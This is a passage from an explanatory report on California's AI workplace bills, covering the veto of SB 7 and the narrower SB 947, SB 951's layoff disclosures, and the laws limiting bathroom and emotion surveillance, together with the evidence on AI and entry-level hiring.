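A newer survey gives similar results for large companies. In July 2026, ResumeTemplates.com surveyed 1,000 managers who used AI to help manage people at firms with more than 500 employees. *3 in 5 Managers Use AI to Decide Who Gets Laid Off* (2026) reports that 43 percent had at least occasionally let AI decide a layoff with no human review. Although 91 percent said they would override a recommendation they disagreed with, managers cannot disagree with a decision they never review. Among those who were very confident in AI's decisions about layoffs, 80 percent let it decide alone at least occasionally.

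Both surveys rely on what managers say about themselves, and neither gives a reliable share for the whole economy. Still, they support Flocks's argument that a law is needed. Becker thought most employers used AI responsibly in hiring, and that may be true, but a handbook policy does not bind employers who use it irresponsibly.

### Entry-level hiring

Flocks also told the senators that AI was automating entry-level jobs and "cutting the bottom rungs off the career ladder." Fournier blamed a broken path from school to work, in which too many graduates lacked the skills employers needed, and recommended training. If that were the main problem, employers would be advertising jobs they couldn't fill. But according to the California State Senate's background paper, postings on Handshake, a job site for students and recent graduates, had fallen 15 percent in a year while applications per job had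 risen 30 percent. These figures suggest a shortage of jobs more than a shortage of skills, and training does not create jobs. They don't show that AI caused the shortage.

Flocks cited a Stanford study as evidence and said she believed Yale and HSBC had found the same thing. The Stanford study supports her claim. It found that in occupations exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell 6 percent between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older workers rose 6 to 9 percent. But the study cautioned that showing AI was the cause would require data from individual firms.

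HSBC's strategists did see AI's effect in graduate hiring in *Is AI already impacting employment* (2025), a note published nine days before the hearing. According to Reuters' *AI takes the desk* (2025), the note drew on British data from the job site Indeed, where the share of jobs advertised for graduates was the lowest since 2018. Because the data are British, they provide little evidence about California.

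The Yale study was Flocks's weakest evidence, and Kinder, who had co-written it with the Yale Budget Lab, was about to testify. Kinder told the senators that the study had found "remarkable continuity" in the labor market since ChatGPT appeared. Workers were not leaving exposed occupations for safer ones, and the unemployed did not come disproportionately from exposed jobs. Kinder said the method would show whether the whole house was on fire but could miss a fire on one stove. The study did find disruption among young workers, as the Stanford study had, but could not establish that AI was responsible. Kinder still thought the evidence was strong enough to start working on solutions.

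Flocks was more careful when Becker asked what the state should measure. She said that outside tech companies, early figures showed a lack of hiring rather than mass layoffs. That claim has held up better. In May 2026, *AI is having ‘a significant and disproportionate’ effect on young workers’ job*, a short summary from Amherst College's career office, the Loeb Center, reported that employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent since 2022 because employers were creating fewer new positions. RBC's *Frozen job ladder* puts unemployment among recent American graduates at about 5.6 percent, compared with 4.3 percent for the whole workforce.

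The timing makes it hard to blame AI for all of this. A 2025 study by Hosseini and Lichtinger, which appears in IE University's *Gen AI and the slowdown in entry-level hiring*, found that junior and senior employment in the United States grew at similar rates until mid-2022 and then diverged, some months before ChatGPT came out in November. The staffing company Adecco Group concluded in *The shrinking ladder* (2026) that hiring in exposed jobs was slowing before ChatGPT and that AI has since sped up the decline. Oxford Economics reports in *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026) that companies cite other reasons for layoffs far more often than AI and do not seem to be replacing workers with it on a significant scale. AI has probably made the job market worse for young workers, but it is not the only reason the market is bad.

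Young people in jobs exposed to AI are a small part of the workforce, so their employment can fall without much effect on the state's totals. While Governor Gavin Newsom was deciding on the legislature's 2026 AI bills, the employment specialist Michael Bernick told CBS News that recent data showed no significant effect from AI on job creation or losses in California overall. Union leaders told the network that they wanted the state to act before the losses came.

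## The federation's AI bills, from veto to law

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, ten days before Flocks asked state senators for human oversight in October 2025. The bill, which McNerney wrote and the federation sponsored, would have required that oversight. In September 2026 Newsom signed a narrower version, SB 947, along with three other federation bills on technology at work.

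SB 7 and SB 947 both regulate "automated decision systems" (ADS), meaning software based on AI, machine learning, statistics or data analytics whose output assists or replaces a human decision and materially affects people. The output must be simplified, such as a score, a classification or a recommendation. The definition excludes spam filters, calculators and plain databases. A program that turns workers' clock-in times into a reliability score is probably an ADS, but a list of those times is not.

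### SB 7 and the veto

According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 7* (2025), the bill covered software that employers used in decisions about pay, schedules, tasks, training, promotion and many other matters, as well as firing. Employers would have had to notify affected workers in writing 30 days before starting to use such a system, and to describe the data it used and any quota it set. Job applicants would also have received a notice.

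The strictest rules applied to discipline, firing and "deactivation" (cutting off a gig worker's access to an app). Employers could not leave these decisions to software alone. If an employer relied mainly on software, a person had to review the output and gather any other relevant information. Workers, including independent contractors, could ask for a copy of the past year's data used in the decision. Employers could not use customer ratings as the only or main input to an ADS.

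The Assembly had weakened the bill by then, removing workers' rights to appeal a decision, correct errors in their data and sue, as well as a ban on software that predicts workers' behavior. The Senate had passed SB 7 27–10 in June, and the Assembly passed the amended version 45–17 on September 11.

The opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce, Uber, many local chambers, and the Society for Human Resource Management, which Fournier represented at the October hearing. Associations of counties and hospital districts also opposed the bill because it covered public employers. The business coalition's main complaint was that the bill applied to any system that "assists" a decision, including small decisions such as who works which shift. The coalition also said that customer reviews might be the only measure of an independent contractor's performance. It warned that workers could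 "correct" their records to erase late arrivals, and it opposed private lawsuits, but the Assembly had removed the rights to correct records and to sue by the final vote.

The Labor Commissioner expected to spend at least $603,000 on enforcement in the first year and $570,000 a year after that, and more if "more than a few dozen" complaints came in annually. The Assembly's fiscal staff thought a few dozen was probably too low for a state with nearly 17 million wage and salary earners. State agencies would also have had to comply as employers. The staff calculated that compliance would cost $3 million a year if ten agencies each hired two people for it, though that estimate included work on appeals that the bill no longer required.

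In his veto message of October 13, which appears in the California Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), Newsom shared McNerney's concern that employers could harm workers with these systems. He gave three reasons for rejecting the bill and did not mention cost. He wrote that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even harmless tools, and that it restricted useful practices, such as rewarding employees for good customer ratings. The state's privacy agency was also about to issue regulations that partly overlapped with the bill, and he wanted to see how well those worked first.

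Newsom's first reason was the strongest. A restaurant that used software to suggest shifts would have had to notify its whole staff, even if the software had never caused a problem. On ratings, Newsom overstated the bill. He wrote that it would "ban this practice altogether," but it allowed employers to use ratings alongside other, weightier evidence. His third reason did not address the bill's central rule, which required a person to check a decision to fire a worker. He described the privacy regulations as helping workers understand how software used their data.

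### What changed in SB 947

McNerney tried again with a new bill in early 2026. In *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings and 90-Day Notice* (2026), the employers' law firm Fisher Phillips noted that the bill dropped the advance notice Newsom had objected to. The bill would also ban predicting workers' behavior. SB 7 had contained such a ban until the Assembly removed it, though the firm described the ban as new.

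The Senate first passed SB 947 by 29–9, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026). Amendments then removed much of what Sen. Jerry McNerney had added or restored. The table draws on a press release from his office about the original bill, the summaries of each version in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), and the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

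| | SB 7 as passed | SB 947 as introduced | SB 947 as signed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice before using an ADS | 30 days | None | None |
| Notice after discipline or firing | If the employer relied mainly on the ADS | If the ADS assisted | If the employer relied mainly on the ADS |
| Human check | Review of the output and any other relevant information | Independent verification | Corroboration, which can use the software's own data |
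| Worker's access to data | Copy of the last 12 months | Copy of the last 12 months | Description only |
| Predicting workers' behavior | No general ban | Banned | No general ban |
| Workers' right to sue | No | Yes | No |
| Penalty | $500 | $500 | $500 per violation |

The signed law, SB 947, also covers fewer people than SB 7, which explicitly protected independent contractors. SB 947 originally had rules for "workers" and for deactivation, but late amendments changed "workers" to "employees" and took deactivation out of the main rules. Under SB 947, the Amazon Flex driver in Flocks's example would first have to show that Amazon was their employer.

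A smaller change affects another of her examples, the "union vulnerability index." SB 7 would have prohibited employers from using an ADS to "identify, profile, predict, or take adverse action against" workers for exercising their legal rights. SB 947 prohibits employers from using one to "predict and take adverse action." Read literally, the new wording lets employers rate how likely their workers are to unionize as long as they do not punish them, although other labor laws may still forbid such ratings.

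Newsom got most of what he had asked for. The final bill dropped the advance notices and the limit on customer ratings, and businesses covered by the privacy agency's regulations must still follow those regulations. The Assembly approved the bill 53–14 on August 30, and the Senate agreed 28–10 the next day.

Business groups still opposed SB 947. In *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026), the California Farm Bureau complained that the bill regulated low-risk uses of software and exposed employers to legal risk. That complaint described SB 7 reasonably well, given its notices about scheduling tools, but it fits SB 947 poorly because nearly all of the new law's requirements apply only when an employer disciplines or fires someone.

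### An example: the slow warehouse worker

Suppose a warehouse uses software that counts the items each worker picks per hour and flags the slowest. It flags one worker three weeks in a row, and her employer wants to dismiss her. The software is an automated decision system (ADS) because it produces a classification that helps a manager decide. Under SB 947, the manager cannot dismiss her based on the flag alone.

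If the flag is the main reason, a person must corroborate it. The reviewer might look at her past evaluations, interview her supervisor or examine her work. If the reviewer learns that her scanner was broken for two of those weeks, the flag is misleading and the employer may not use it to dismiss her. If the reviewer corroborates the flag, the employer can dismiss her, but it must give her a separate written notice when it informs her of the decision. The notice must state that the employer relied mainly on an ADS, that a person corroborated the result, whom she can contact, and that the employer may not retaliate against her for using her rights. She can then ask for a meaningful description of the data about her that the software used.

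The corroboration requirement is weak because the reviewer may use the same data that produced the flag. A manager could open the scanner log, confirm that the software had counted correctly, and stop there, even though the log would not show that a blocked aisle had slowed the worker down. The original bill's independent verification would have been closer to the oversight Flocks wanted. The signed law requires the reviewer to reject an incomplete flag, but not to have any particular expertise or to hear from the worker.

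An employer might also claim that the flag was only one of several factors, in which case it would owe her neither the review nor the notice. SB 947 does not define "primarily," but it makes this defense harder. Once someone shows the Labor Commissioner or a court that the employer used an ADS, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely mainly on the software or that it followed the rules. It is hard for the worker to find out that the employer used any software, now that employers don't have to announce it in advance.

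Warehouse workers still have some protection here under AB 701, the warehouse quota law, which SB 947 leaves in place. A warehouse employer must give new hires a written description of its quotas, and it cannot punish anyone for missing a quota it never disclosed.

### SB 951 and layoffs caused by AI

SB 951, by Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, was cut even more before it reached the governor. GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) includes the signed text and a summary of an early version, which would have required employers to give 90 days' notice before AI or other automation displaced 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less. Those workers would have had the first chance at the employer's other jobs, and an employer that gave no notice would have owed them back pay. Employers would also have had to give notice when they permanently stopped hiring for a job because of AI.

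By June 22, the bill required only 60 days' notice, and only for layoffs of 50 or more workers that automation caused "in whole," according to an analysis by Thomson Reuters (2026). The signed law instead adds information to the notices that California's layoff law, Cal-WARN, already required 60 days before a mass layoff or closure at workplaces with 75 or more employees. It requires no separate notice for AI layoffs. If AI or other automation caused the layoffs wholly or in substantial part, the employer must report how many jobs the technology eliminated, what tasks it will take over, and what type of system it is. The words "in substantial part" make this causation test broader than the June version's, because few layoffs have a single cause.

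If a company replaced 40 call-center workers with AI and kept the center open, the early version of the bill would have given them 90 days' notice and first claim on other jobs. The signed law would not cover them, because a mass layoff must involve at least 50 workers. If the company replaced 60 workers, they would get the 60 days' notice that was already required, with the reason stated at the top of the notice. The employer decides whether AI was a substantial cause, so one that wants to avoid publicity can blame a reorganization.

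The law is more useful for gathering information. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026) describes a lack of reliable data on when and where AI contributes to layoffs and hiring freezes. The state's Employment Development Department must publish summaries of the layoff notices, including a statewide one each quarter. These summaries won't cover hiring, where Flocks had told senators the early effects were showing up. Instead of requiring notices about hiring, the law requires the department to report to the legislature on AI and hiring by January 1, 2028. The report has to include only one of four items listed in the law, so the department could summarize existing research without giving advice on requiring such notices.

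The Assembly passed SB 951 by 56–15 and the Senate gave final approval by 29–10, both on August 31.

### Bathrooms and emotions

The other two bills limit surveillance. AB 1331, by Assemblymember Sade Elhawary, bars employers from using cameras, location trackers and other surveillance tools to monitor employees in workplace bathrooms. Employees may leave tracking devices outside unless the law requires them to stay available during breaks. Employers can still require badges and personal alarms for safety or identification if the devices don't record sound or video and contain no AI, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1331 (Elhawary)* shows that in 2025 the bill also covered locker rooms, changing areas, breakrooms, lactation spaces and cafeterias. The version Newsom signed covers none of these spaces.

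AB 1883, by Assemblymember Isaac Bryan, bars employers from using AI surveillance to infer employees' emotions or to collect neural data (measurements of activity in the nervous system). An early version also banned gait recognition and most facial recognition, according to a California Legislature analysis. The law might prohibit the coffee-cup alerts that Flocks had described in call centers. However, the signed text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) does not define "emotional state," so an employer could argue that sounding tired is not an emotion.

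As signed, AB 1883 restricts productivity monitoring and systems that control access to worksites only if they use AI to read emotions or collect neural data, though the Farm Bureau described the bill as severely restricting both. Employees also appear to have no right to sue under the law. The Farm Bureau reported that they could, but the California Hospital Association's *AB 1883 (Bryan, D-Los Angeles)* records that amendments removed that right. A leftover clause still mentions an employee recovering a penalty, and lawyers may argue over what it means.

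### The bills that failed

AB 1221, Bryan's 2025 bill on workplace surveillance, would have required employers to give 30 days' notice before introducing a surveillance tool. It would also have banned facial, gait and emotion recognition and limited the sale of workers' data, according to the California Hospital Association's *AB 1221 (Bryan, D-Culver City)*. The Assembly Appropriations Committee held the bill in May 2025, and it died in January 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1221* (2026). AB 1883 keeps its ban on emotion recognition.

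AB 2027, which the federation sponsored in 2026, addressed replacement more directly. It would have stopped employers from using workers' personal information to train AI to do those workers' jobs, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and would have let workers or their unions sue. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations opposed it. The Appropriations Committee held that bill as well, on May 14, according to the California Hospital Association's *AB 2027 (Ward, D-San Diego)*.

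News coverage of the signings was divided on how well labor had done. CalMatters first published its report as *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (2026), while Newsom was still deciding on several bills, and later changed "only some" to "most." "Most" is accurate by number of bills. Four of the five federation bills from 2026 described above became law, and Newsom also signed bills from other unions, including one that keeps licensed professionals in charge of clinical decisions and one that prevents California State University from replacing faculty with AI.

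Workers got only some of what the federation's bills contained. They did not get advance notice of the software that manages them, a right to sue, extra time before an AI layoff or any control over the use of their data to train a replacement. Gonzalez declared victory in the announcement by the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) but acknowledged that there was "clearly still work to be done."

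### Start dates and enforcement

SB 947 takes effect on July 1, 2027. The other three specify no date, so they take effect on January 1, 2027, the usual date for new California laws according to the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce SB 947 and both surveillance laws. The penalty per violation is up to $500 under the surveillance laws and a flat $500 under SB 947. A company that fired 20 people without the required review would owe $10,000 if each firing counted as one violation. That is little for a large employer, although a court can also award punitive damages and order the company to stop. Because workers have no clear right to sue under these laws, much of the enforcement depends on the commissioner, whose office already had a large backlog of wage claims.

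### Who did the work

Gonzalez was the public voice of the campaign. She spoke for the federation in its own announcement and in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), a report on the final SB 947 vote from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Flocks's colleague Ivan Fernández, who appears in hearing transcripts as "Yvonne," testified for AB 1221 and SB 947. The Teamsters co-sponsored SB 947 and both surveillance bills.

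Flocks's clearest connection is to SB 951, which she discussed before the Assembly's labor committee on June 10, 2026. As the federation's legislative director, she may well have helped plan the campaign or negotiate the amendments, but there is no direct evidence that she did. The Senate's analysis of SB 7 and the texts of the 2026 laws name legislators and organizations but not the staff who drafted or negotiated the language.

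SB 947 originally required independent verification, an idea that predates Flocks's exchange with McNerney at the October hearing. The federation had already asked for "independent, corroborating evidence" in its argument for SB 7, before the veto. Flocks may have helped shape that argument.
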